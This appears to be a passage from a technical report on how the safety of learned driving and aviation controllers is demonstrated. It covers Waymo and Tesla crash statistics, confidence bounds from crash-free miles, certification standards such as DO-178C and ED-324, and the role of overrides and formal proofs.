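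A stricter rule for returning to service would send repaired software back through the earlier stages, like a new release. Waiting for a quiet period in public service is a slow and risky substitute. Eight entries in 37 days is about one every 4.6 days, so even if the repair had no effect, there would be a 5% chance of two weeks without one. The wait would need to be longer because entries cluster, with several cars driving into the same closure. If the eight entries came from only four closures, the same confidence would take four weeks. During that time, each failure would put a driverless car among road workers.

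Safety drivers could gather this evidence faster by deliberately taking cars past known closures and stopping any car that tried to enter. With 150 varied closures and no attempted entries, engineers could say with 95% confidence that the rate of attempted entries was below about one in 50. Showing a rate below one in 500 would take 1,500 closures with no attempted entries. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that California's restriction remains until Waymo corrects the problems, so regulators will also have to decide how many closures are enough.

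## Arguing from miles driven for end-to-end driving policies

Counting how often a car stays out of closed lanes tests a single behaviour. Companies more often cite the total distance their cars have driven and how rarely they crash as evidence of safety. This evidence matters most for an end-to-end policy, in which one neural network turns sensor data into driving commands or a trajectory, because an assessor has few separate parts to examine.

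### One network from cameras to steering

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is the best-known example of an end-to-end driving policy. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, said in October 2025 that FSD's network takes in camera video, the car's motion and the planned route, and produces steering and acceleration commands.

If a car's software has separate stages, engineers can often trace a mistake to one of them. In an end-to-end network, a mistake is spread over a huge number of weights that have no individual meaning. Training the network to also output a map of nearby objects helps engineers find faults. But a cyclist can appear on the map without affecting the steering command.

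Wayve, a British company that develops driving software for carmakers, has published research on how such networks learn. In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), Kendall and colleagues trained a policy to follow a lane along 250 metres of road using one camera. The reward was the distance the car covered before the safety driver took over. Later Wayve publications describe GAIA-1, which generates driving video, and LINGO-2, which drives and comments on its actions. None of these publications gives a crash rate that an assessor could compare with human driving.

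The driver is the main check on the network in driver-assistance products. Tesla tells owners that *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* needs active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. Nissan plans to use Wayve's software in a driver-assistance system from its 2027 financial year. Neither Tesla nor Wayve has given outsiders an equivalent of Mobileye's published formulas.

Tesla also runs robotaxis, which started in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors on board. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that on 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service there with Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. Nobody in a Cybercab can brake, so the safety argument cannot rely on an occupant to do so.

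Waymo's software has something in common with end-to-end policies. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026), a set of slides for a 2026 conference, shows a foundation model that turns sensor data into driving actions, among other outputs. But a separate onboard layer checks each trajectory, so Waymo's crash record reflects the network and the checks together. It can't be used as evidence for a network that drives without those checks.

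### What a clean record can prove

Suppose serious events happen at random, at an average rate of λ per mile. The probability of seeing none in n miles is e^(−λn). To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Any rate above about 3/n would have had less than a 5% chance of producing such a record, so we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below that. The bounds for the ENEOS column and the Loon balloons came from the same formula.

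Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* reports a recent example of this argument. Even if we accept Tesla's judgement of what counts as "notable", 380,000 miles without such an incident only puts an upper bound of about 8 per million miles on the rate. By Waymo's estimate, human drivers in its cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. A fleet with twice that rate would still have about a 6% chance of driving 380,000 miles without an injury crash.

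Deaths are much rarer, so the distances are much longer. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show that their rate was no higher. They treated each mile as a trial that the car survives with probability R = 1 − 0.0000000109:

n = ln(1 − 0.95)/ln(R) ≈ 275 million miles

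A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. Even 200 million miles without a death would only put an upper bound of 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles on the cars' death rate, so it could still be over a third higher than that of human drivers.

Each death during the test raises the distance needed.

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
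|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

These distances are only enough if the cars are much safer than people, because a fleet with the human death rate would have three deaths on average in 275 million miles. A fleet that was 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive about 5 billion miles to show it by Kalra and Paddock's method. If a fleet's death rate were close to the human rate, estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths expected over that distance.

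When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, had driven 1.3 million miles with 55 cars. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost exactly the distance in their example. But the zero-death formula doesn't apply to that record, because Waymo cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for instance, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another vehicle. Waymo didn't cause that crash, but the death still counts in the comparison because the human death rate also includes deaths that the other driver caused. Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths.

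All these calculations assume that the cars and their use stay the same. Lorenzo Strigini, a specialist in software reliability, makes this point in a message quoted in Jones (2025), *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Strigini agrees that a company relying only on accident-free driving would have to wait a long time before it could claim an acceptable level of safety.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

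Injuries are common enough to compare much sooner. In a peer-reviewed study of 7.1 million driverless miles, Kusano and colleagues found that Waymo's cars had 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers. A second peer-reviewed study extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles. Waymo's latest figures use the same methods and cover 271.3 million miles.

| Crashes, whoever was at fault | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
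|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

The intervals follow from the number of Waymo crashes in each row, if we treat the human benchmark as exact. The first is the widest because Waymo had only about three crashes in that row, where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if it is recorded as serious in a police report, and leaves it out if it can't obtain the report in time. Adding three serious crashes to the count would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

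The improvement varies by type of crash. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, and Waymo's cars had 15. For rear-end crashes, the figures are 169 and 88. A robotaxi can avoid hitting the car in front but has less control over being hit from behind.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, checked Waymo's record independently. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) uses crash reports that a federal order requires companies to file. Many describe scrapes that a human driver would never report, so the researchers read the descriptions of 736 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the incidents.

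The researchers counted 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio of the two rates is 0.32, with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40. Waymo's rate was lower than the human rate by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, but Waymo had driven very little there. The study relies on Waymo's own mileage figures and on subjective judgements, though the researchers counted doubtful cases against Waymo.

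### How the human benchmark changes the answer

Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues report 1.27. Waymo adjusts for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to police, and the same adjustment would raise 1.27 to about 1.9. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from geography. Teoh and colleagues' figure covers the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and dense districts have more crashes per mile.

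A car with 2 injury crashes per million miles would have a rate 70% below the first benchmark and 57% above the second. Waymo's rate is below both. In the IIHS study, its injury crash rate in San Francisco was 0.31, which is 76% below the human rate.

Newer human-driven cars are a harder comparison because they have features such as automatic emergency braking. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall. Compared with recent human-driven models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the age of human-driven cars explains little of Waymo's advantage.

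The benchmark also includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers, so it shows how Waymo compares with the driving it might replace, but not how Waymo compares with a careful person. Waymo uses the NIEON driver model for the second comparison, because nobody knows how many miles real people drive while sober and attentive.

Empty cars also make the injury figures look better. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, 31 of the 64 Waymos that crashed were empty. Crashes caused only property damage for 81% of the empty cars and 55% of the occupied ones. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, so the airbag comparison avoids this problem, and it shows a similar reduction.

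The published comparisons leave out freeways, so they can't show whether Waymo is safe there. They also came after Waymo decided to remove the driver. Waymo describes them as a retrospective check on its safety case, which has to justify each release beforehand.

### Who gets credit for supervised miles?

Tesla can cite far more miles. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles with FSD engaged in the United States and Canada, or one every 5.3 million miles. According to Electrek, Tesla's figure for the average US driver is one every 660,000 miles, which would make FSD eight times safer.

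Chance is a minor problem with so many collisions. The 95% interval runs from one collision per 5.0 million miles to one per 5.7 million. The more serious errors come from what Tesla counts and what it compares, and driving more miles doesn't reduce them.

Carrier Management (2026), republishing a Reuters investigation, reports that Tesla compared the rate of its own crashes in which airbags deployed with a federal rate that included much milder crashes. Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter to NHTSA explaining that the federal rate counts crashes in which a vehicle was towed. If airbags deployed in only half of those crashes, counting the same kind of crash in both rates would cut Tesla's advantage from eight times to four.

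Tesla's cars are also much newer than the average American car. Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* examines the company's November 2025 report, in which FSD on highways went 8.9 million miles per major collision, 5.9 times the US average of 1.5 million. But human-driven Teslas with active safety features went 5 million miles per major collision, which reduces FSD's advantage to 1.8 times.

Tesla calls this comparison within its own fleet the most direct and statistically valid one, because the same systems record both sets of collisions. The comparison removes the mismatch between airbags and towing, and most of the difference in vehicle age, but it can't remove differences in where and when people use FSD. Suppose cars have 0.2 major collisions per million miles on easy roads and 0.6 on hard ones, whether FSD or a person is driving. If FSD does 80% of its miles on easy roads and people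 do 40% of theirs there, FSD averages 0.28 collisions per million miles and people average 0.44. FSD then appears 36% safer even though it prevented no collisions.

Tesla reports highway data separately, which helps, but Koopman considers its definition of a highway unclear. Even on the same road, FSD may drive the easier miles. Koopman cites reports that FSD switches off in sun glare, which leaves the human to drive in conditions where crashes are more likely.

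The collision count also depends on the time window. Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was active in the five seconds before impact, while the federal reporting order uses 30 seconds. If FSD gets a car into trouble and the driver takes over but crashes eight seconds later, Tesla's comparison doesn't count it as an FSD collision. Koopman adds that some severe crashes destroy the equipment that would have reported them.

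None of these corrections separates the network's performance from the driver's. Suppose the network's errors cause every major collision with FSD engaged, and the driver catches 90% of the errors that would otherwise cause one. The network alone would then have a major collision every 530,000 miles. If the driver catches 99%, the distance falls to 53,000 miles. Both cases fit Tesla's figure of 5.3 million miles per major collision, so that figure can't show whether the car would be safe without a driver.

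Supervised driving provides training data. Electrek reports that in January 2026 Elon Musk estimated that Tesla needed about 10 billion miles of driving data for safe unsupervised driving, up from the 6 billion he had suggested earlier. Collecting that much data may improve the network, but it doesn't test whether the network can drive without supervision.

Tesla has drawn much larger conclusions. According to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof*, a Tesla policy manager told Swedish regulators that FSD could save 32,000 lives. The estimate used US data and assumed every vehicle was a Tesla running FSD, so it applied the flawed comparison to every driver and road in the country.

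### Fourteen robotaxi crashes

Tesla's critics can make the reverse mistake. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) counts the crashes in the company's reports to NHTSA. Fortune (2026) divides an estimated 800,000 miles by those 14 crashes to get one crash every 57,000 miles. It compares this with one minor collision every 229,000 miles in Tesla's own data and one crash every 500,000 miles in NHTSA's. It concludes that the robotaxis crash four or eight times as often as people, depending on which figure is used.

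But robotaxi companies have to report incidents that human drivers often don't. If only 22% of Tesla's 14 crashes were serious enough to report to police, as in the IIHS sample, Tesla had about three such crashes, or 3.9 per million miles, compared with the IIHS rate of 3.48 for human drivers in Austin. If all 14 were, Tesla's rate would be 17.5, about five times the human rate.

The true figure probably lies between these two. NHTSA raised its reporting threshold in June 2025, so Tesla's reports should include fewer trivial incidents than the older reports IIHS studied. Three crashes are consistent with a rate anywhere from 0.8 to 11 per million miles, and Fortune had to estimate the mileage. The data therefore don't establish that Tesla's robotaxis were safer than human drivers or that Fortune's ratios are correct. Many of the miles were also driven with a safety monitor on board, so these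 figures have the same problem as those from supervised driving.

### Redacted reports and missing mileage

Reading the crash descriptions could narrow that range, but outsiders can't read most of them for driver-assistance crashes. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 crash reports, about 85% of the industry's total. Tesla redacts the description in 99.9% of them, and it nearly always redacts the software version and whether the car was inside its approved operating area. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their descriptions.

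As Lambert accepts, the large number of reports doesn't show that Tesla's system is worse, because Tesla owners probably drive more miles with driver assistance than anyone else. But because of the redactions, outsiders can't repeat the IIHS method or check whether crashes became more common after an update. Journalists have instead matched the unredacted details to local news. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes further cases found this way. Such matching can establish that particular deaths happened, but not how often they happen.

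More information about the robotaxis may now be public. *Tesla Robotaxi Austin Safety Record*, from BASENOR, a company that sells Tesla accessories, describes 17 reported events in the first year, one of which put someone in hospital.

The other gap is mileage, which no national rule requires companies to report, and Teoh and colleagues could calculate rates only for Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage and covers every company that files reports. If a fleet's junction crashes fall by more than its other crashes, they become a smaller share of the total. But a fleet that crashed ten times as often in every category would have the same mix, so this method can't establish that a fleet is safe.

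### When an update replaces the driver

A driving network may change every few weeks, and each update could make the car safer or more dangerous. Counting only the miles since the last update would discard useful evidence, because most of the driving behaviour may be unchanged, but counting all earlier miles assumes that no update made the car more dangerous. Waymo's published totals combine many releases, since separating them by release would leave too few crashes in each group.

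Conservative Bayesian inference is a compromise between these extremes. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply it to driverless cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a probability for every possible crash rate and updates those probabilities as evidence arrives. Few assessors could defend such a detailed starting point. The conservative version starts with a simpler statement, such as a probability θ that the crash rate is no higher than some low value ε. It then assumes the least favourable probabilities that fit that statement.

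Suppose the target is a rate of at most p, and the new software has driven n miles without a crash. The least favourable case puts the probability θ exactly at ε, the good rate that makes a clean record least likely. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above p, the bad rate that makes a clean record most likely. The confidence that the software meets the target is then at least

θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

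An assessor can base θ partly on the old version's record. Suppose the assessor is 95% sure that the old version had no more than 0.03 serious-injury crashes per million miles, and 95% sure that the update made the car no more dangerous. At worst, the two 5% doubts don't overlap and add up to 10%, so θ is 90%. The table shows how many crash-free miles the new version then needs for 95% confidence that its crash rate is below Waymo's human benchmark of 0.21.

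| Confidence that the update made nothing worse | θ | New crash-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 0 |
| 95% | 90% | 4.2 million |
| 80% | 75% | 10.3 million |
| 55% | 50% | 16.4 million |

The 3/n rule, which ignores the old record, would require 14.3 million miles. Evidence about the update therefore saves a lot of driving if it is good and none if it is weak. It has to come from somewhere other than the new miles, such as from replaying recordings with both versions or testing the changed behaviour directly.

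A large fleet can cover 4 million miles quickly; Waymo drives millions of miles a week. The method is harder to apply to deaths, because the old version's own record would be too short to justify a high θ. It can also miss a fault that appears only in certain situations. For example, Waymo's August 2025 release may have been no worse on average, even though it made the cars pass stopped school buses.

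### Failure rates too low to test

Demonstrating reliability in aviation would take even more testing than in Kalra and Paddock's driving examples. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined the problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Demonstrating the aviation threshold of one failure in a billion hours takes 3 billion hours without a failure by the 3/n rule, or about 340,000 years on one computer. Ten thousand computers running together would still need 34 years, and a change to the software could mean starting the test again.

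Road deaths are less rare. At an average of 30 mph, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one every 3 million hours, so demonstrating that rate would take about 9 million crash-free hours. A fleet of 3,000 cars driving 12 hours a day would finish in just over eight months, but it would have to drive on public roads before anyone knew whether it met the standard.

Mobileye argues that using two independent sensing systems reduces the testing needed. Butler and Finelli reject this reasoning for software, because separately written programs can fail on the same difficult inputs. Testing whether the failures are unrelated would take about as long as testing the combined system. Rare-event simulation can reduce the number of runs needed, but only for failures that the simulator can produce.

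Their argument applies to testing a system as a black box. Engineers can still prove properties of a small component or add an interlock that fails in a simple, well-understood way. An end-to-end driving network offers few opportunities for such proofs, but if a separate checker monitors its trajectories, assessors can examine that checker too.

### A repeated fault behind a good average

Even a long and fair comparison can hide a dangerous habit. A fleet's overall crash rate is an average over situations, weighted by how many miles it drives in each. Suppose a robotaxi has 80% fewer crashes than human drivers in 99.99% of its miles, and 100 times as many in the remaining 0.01%. Relative to the human rate, its overall rate is

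0.9999 × 0.2 + 0.0001 × 100 ≈ 0.21

A fleet can have 79% fewer crashes than human drivers and still have a fault that makes it more dangerous than a human driver to children crossing the road in a rare situation. The 95% interval for Waymo's injury crashes is several points wide, so a one-point difference caused by the fault would not show up. The fault may also cause no crashes for months, because people usually get out of the way.

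This is why regulators can recall a vehicle that has a good overall record. Koopman notes that Tesla has already recalled FSD over dangerous driving behaviour. Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment* describes an investigation, opened in October 2025, into whether about 2.9 million Teslas with FSD fail to obey traffic signals and stop signs. Tesla's claim of a low collision rate, even if correct, would not show whether the cars obey them.

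In a newer case, NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast in school zones while the lower limits are in force. NHTSA opened a review on 9 October 2026 and hasn't decided whether to grant the petition. The file lists no crashes or injuries. The petition links to three videos, which can't show how often the cars speed.

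Tesla could test this allegation without waiting for a crash. Each trip through an active school zone shows whether the car kept to the limit, so 3,000 trips without speeding would put an upper bound of about one in 1,000 on the rate of speeding. If each zone is a fifth of a mile long, that is only 600 miles of driving. The trips would have to cover many zones, because 3,000 passes of one well-marked school would show little about how the car behaves where a sign is faded or half hidden by a tree.

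## Why fielded systems lean on overrides and testing

Companies that run learned controllers base their case for safety on command limits, independent protection systems, tests, operating records and people who can step in. None has publicly cited a formal guarantee as its main reason for deploying a controller. The guarantees may cover the wrong properties or depend on facts that nobody can establish. Regulators may give them too little credit, or overrides may be enough and cost less. Each explanation fits some machines better than others.

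### A budget for collisions

The constrained Markov decision process limits an average. If a robotaxi company sets the limit at 0.001 collisions per trip, a fleet that has 1,000 collisions in a million trips meets it exactly. If trips are five miles long, human drivers at Waymo's benchmark rate have one injury crash in about 53,000 trips, so the limit allows about 53 collisions for every injury crash that human drivers would have.

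If one trip in a thousand passes a stopped school bus, a policy that crashed at every such bus and nowhere else would also stay within the budget.

The company could lower the collision budget to one per million trips, but someone would then have to show that the trained policy meets it. The usual way is to run the policy and count collisions. By the 3/n rule, that takes 3 million trips without a collision. The result is test evidence, even if there is a theorem about the training method.

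The theorems themselves can be very loose. *Constrained Policy Optimization* proves that after a training update that satisfies the algorithm's own constraints, the new policy's expected cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

Here d is the budget, γ is the discount factor and δ limits how far one update may change the policy. ε is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, that could come from taking one action from the new policy instead of the old one. With γ = 0.99 and both δ and ε at 0.01, the second term is 14. The theorem would then permit 14 collisions on a trip with a budget of 0.001.

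Other guarantees limit the harm a policy does while it learns, but most of the policies in this field learned in simulators or from old records, where a mistake hurts nobody. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, said in its 2024 guidance that it would not yet accept systems that learn in service.

This criticism does not apply to shields and control barrier functions, because they restrict every command rather than an average. Engineers already use the simplest kind of shield in cooling controllers that discard any setpoint outside a permitted range. This guarantees that every setpoint applied is within the range, and the proof is trivial. A shield that guarantees a safe hall temperature, or a safe distance to the next car, needs a model of how the world responds to commands.

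### What a proof takes for granted

A proof about a machine's behaviour needs a model of the machine and its surroundings, a written requirement, and measurements that can be trusted. Walking robots lack such a model because nobody knows the friction of the next patch of floor. The building managers who worked with Luo and colleagues struggled to write down their requirements.

Driving has a harder version of the same problem. Safety requirements refer to pedestrians, distances and right of way, while the network receives pixels. Nobody can write down which arrays of pixels contain a pedestrian, so "the car brakes for every pedestrian" can't be stated as a theorem about the network's input. Zheng and colleagues propose that perception software pass on explicit objects, each with its uncertainty and the conditions in which the detection is reliable. Engineers would then prove properties of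 the software that uses those objects, and the proofs would assume that perception is accurate.

A proof that a car's planner is safe assumes that its perception is correct, so the proof's value depends on how often perception fails. Suppose the planner makes a dangerous error once every 10,000 hours and perception makes one every 1,000 hours. Over 100,000 hours, that is 10 planning errors and 100 perception errors, so a perfect proof of the planner would remove 9% of the total. If better sensors first cut the perception errors to 1, the same proof would remove 91% of the remaining errors. A company whose car still has the original sensors should work on perception, and it will learn more from tests than from a proof.

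Every safety case rests on assumptions. Relying on a simulation means assuming that its tyres are realistic, and relying on an operating record means assuming that next year will resemble last year. These assumptions often go unstated. Anyone writing a proof has to state its assumptions, so an assessor can challenge specific ones, such as the braking rates in Mobileye's following distance. Engineers can also monitor a stated assumption in service, as with a pressure gauge on the tank's supply pipe.

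This reply is right about pressure and friction but weaker for perception. According to *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), any performance guarantee on unseen data requires checking that live inputs fit the distribution identified during development. But this check is hard to get right, because a network can assign high confidence to its output even when the input is unlike anything in its training data.

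### Evidence that aviation regulators accept

Aviation has the most demanding rules for software, and its main standard, DO-178C (2011), fits neural networks badly. Under DO-178C, developers trace every requirement to the code that implements it and test the code against the requirement. They also measure structural coverage, checking that the tests have run the code's statements and branches. For example, if a program contains the rule "above 93 litres, keep the valve closed" and no test fills the tank that far, the coverage figure shows that some of the code was never run.

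Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain why conventional software certification fails for neural networks. A network's behaviour comes from data, not from written requirements, and its weights have no meaning that a reviewer could trace. Every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage and provide almost no evidence of safety.

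DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets developers of conventional software use formal analysis to meet some objectives that they would otherwise meet by testing. The obstacle to doing this for a network is the lack of precise requirements to prove.

The rules also depend on how much harm a failure could do. Aviation sorts functions into design assurance levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. EASA will at first accept machine learning only in items at level C or below, and only if developers trained it offline by supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers. The rules are no looser for a network that is a small part of a larger system.

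EASA's 2024 guidance lists what developers should show, including tests against requirements, stable output when sensors are noisy, and robust behaviour in adverse conditions. It also calls for a numerical bound on how much worse a network may perform in service than in development. One formula in the guidance puts this gap, with probability 1 − δ, below

√[(v log(2N/v) + log(1/δ)) / N]

where N is the number of training examples. The other quantity, v, is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that models of that design could label in every possible way. For v = 600,000 and a million examples, the bound is 0.85, so a network with no errors in training might still be wrong 85% of the time in service. Bringing the bound down to 1% would take about 75 billion examples.

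EASA acknowledges that the bounds from learning theory are often too large to be useful, and suggests using a large separate test set in the meantime. With n independent tests, Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap between the measured and true error rates to at most √(log(1/δ)/(2n)), with confidence 1 − δ. For a million tests, that is 0.12 percentage points with 95% confidence. This guarantee is much stronger than the one from learning theory, but still far too weak for a critical function. At one decision a second, a 0.12% error rate means about four errors an hour.

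The guidance describes formal methods as a "promising" way to show robustness, though EASA considered them limited to local evaluations. A local proof shows that the output stays acceptable when the inputs in one test case change slightly. For a network with five inputs, if each proof covers 1% of each input's range on either side of the test case, covering every possible input takes at least 50⁵ proofs, or about 312 million. The ACAS Xu proofs covered much larger regions, but those networks were tiny. EASA and the avionics company Collins Aerospace tried formal methods on a network that estimates how long mechanical bearings will last. They concluded in 2023 that the methods could serve several certification objectives, but that the tools would have to handle larger models.

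*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* pushes the point further.

The 2026 paper argues that statistical testing alone can't meet EASA's objectives, because no finite set of tests can establish correct behaviour across a large input space. That is a good reason to want proofs, but they aren't available for large networks.

### Rules still in draft

The standard meant to fill the gap, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is late. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. The committee's slides at that time, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the publication target, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives 31 December 2026. The first edition will cover only levels C and D. It adds a development process for the learned part's requirements, data, training and verification, after which the existing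 software and hardware standards apply.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is further behind. Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, of Delft University of Technology, found no adequate accepted way to show that an RL system complies with air transport rules. In June, EASA (2026) added RL to a proposed new version of its guidance. A separate study of what ED-324 lacks for RL is due in June 2027. Binding European rules will take longer. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the comment period on the first proposal closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation.

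The FAA, the US regulator, works case by case instead. Collins Aerospace proposed a small level D neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the company described the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results. The FAA agreed that this kind of evidence could show compliance.

FAA-sponsored researchers are also looking at more critical uses. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) build a safety argument for a hypothetical network that helps keep an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. The argument has to establish three properties: intent (the specified behaviour is what people need), correctness (the system behaves as specified) and innocuity (anything extra in the system does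 no unacceptable harm). A proof could support correctness, but it couldn't show that the specification was right.

### Standards for cars and other autonomous products

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Under it, developers derive safety requirements for the learned part, control the quality of its data, test it, analyse how it could fail and monitor it in use. They then combine the evidence into an assurance argument. UL 4600, first published in 2020, applies to autonomous products more generally. It requires a safety case and lists hazards and topics that the case must address, without prescribing a design or a pass mark.

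| Document | Status in December 2026 | Place of formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | In use since 2011 | Accepted for conventional software through DO-333 |
| EASA guidance | 2024 version published, extension to RL in draft | Promising for robustness, not required |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, for levels C and D | No known requirement |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published | Possible evidence, not required |
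| UL 4600 | Published and since revised | Possible evidence, not required |

None of these standards is known to require a formal proof of a learned component, but they all allow one. A company with a strong proof could already include it in a UL 4600 safety case. The standards also can't explain the choices of companies that didn't have to follow them. For example, aviation rules didn't prevent Google from proving properties of its cooling controller, or Boston Dynamics from proving properties of Spot. The lack of credit for proofs is a good explanation for why aircraft, and chemical plants under IEC 61511, rely on overrides and testing, but a poor one for most other machines.

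### The price of an override

An interlock doesn't depend on the network's weights, so engineers can retrain the network without redesigning the interlock. A proof about the network, however, applies only to the version they analysed. Exact verification tools could take months to check even the small ACAS Xu networks at all speeds, and a driving network may change every few weeks.

Regulators in several industries seem to favour independent monitors, hard limits and a person who can override the system. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, find that nuclear, aviation and space sources converge on this arrangement. They acknowledge that the sources range from a proposed rule to research papers, and their company develops a system built on this pattern.

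But overrides have drawbacks that are rarely mentioned alongside their benefits. Google gave up some energy savings by narrowing its controller's range. An override can also create a hazard if it acts at the wrong moment. Waymo's requests for human confirmation left cars blocking junctions during a power cut, and a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while performing its pull-over manoeuvre.

Companies also seldom publish how often their overrides fail. For a simple interlock, engineers can estimate the average probability of failure when needed as

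λT/2

where λ is the rate of hidden dangerous faults and T is the time between full tests. With 0.02 such faults a year, an interlock tested annually fails about one time in 100. If the plant tests it every five years, that becomes one in 20. The hardware is the same, so an assessor who sees only the design can't tell the two apart.

No such formula exists for a remote agent or a safety driver. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and calls for a workable role with training, alerts and a means of recovery. Staged exercises can partly measure how well operators perform that role. If they catch all 300 realistic, unexpected faults in a test, we can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about 1% of faults of that kind. Few published safety accounts include such a figure.

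### Where formal methods matter more than they seem to

Runtime assurance, the most widely used kind of override, began as a formal idea. With a good model, engineers can find the recovery region of a Simplex system using a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the target state that keeps falling while the simple controller is running. If the measure is below some value when that controller takes over, it stays below that value, so engineers only have to choose a value for which all states below it are within the safety limits. Many industrial fallbacks keep this structure but rely on experience instead of the calculation, so the theory has shaped even designs that were never proved safe.

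Today's tools can also verify small monitors, and the proofs still hold after the network is retrained. Unproved overrides therefore lose much of their advantage in time and effort.

Such monitors could have helped in two of the robotaxi failures. Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for school buses and then drove on too soon, which suggests that they had recognised the buses. A separate rule could have kept each car stationary while the software detected flashing red lights, whatever the new prediction method produced. Koopman has proposed a rule that a car must not move until it has located every vulnerable road user. This would have prevented the dragging after the Cruise collision, provided the rule counted a person the car had lost track of as not located. Engineers could verify either rule without analysing the driving network. Neither rule would have helped with the closed freeway lanes,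 where the software failed to recognise the construction zone.

Companies may also rely on proofs that they don't publish. Waymo has not released the rules in its validation layer, and some of its simpler checks could be formally verified. A company's silence is only weak evidence that it doesn't rely on a proof. If a fifth of companies relied on one and half of those said so, 11% of the companies that said nothing would be relying on one.

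Verification tools are improving, but the systems they have to verify are also growing. Reluplex handled networks with 300 hidden neurons in 2017. In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues still described severe problems of scale and specification for large foundation models, and recommended concentrating proofs on smaller components and the interfaces between them.

### No known approval based on a proof

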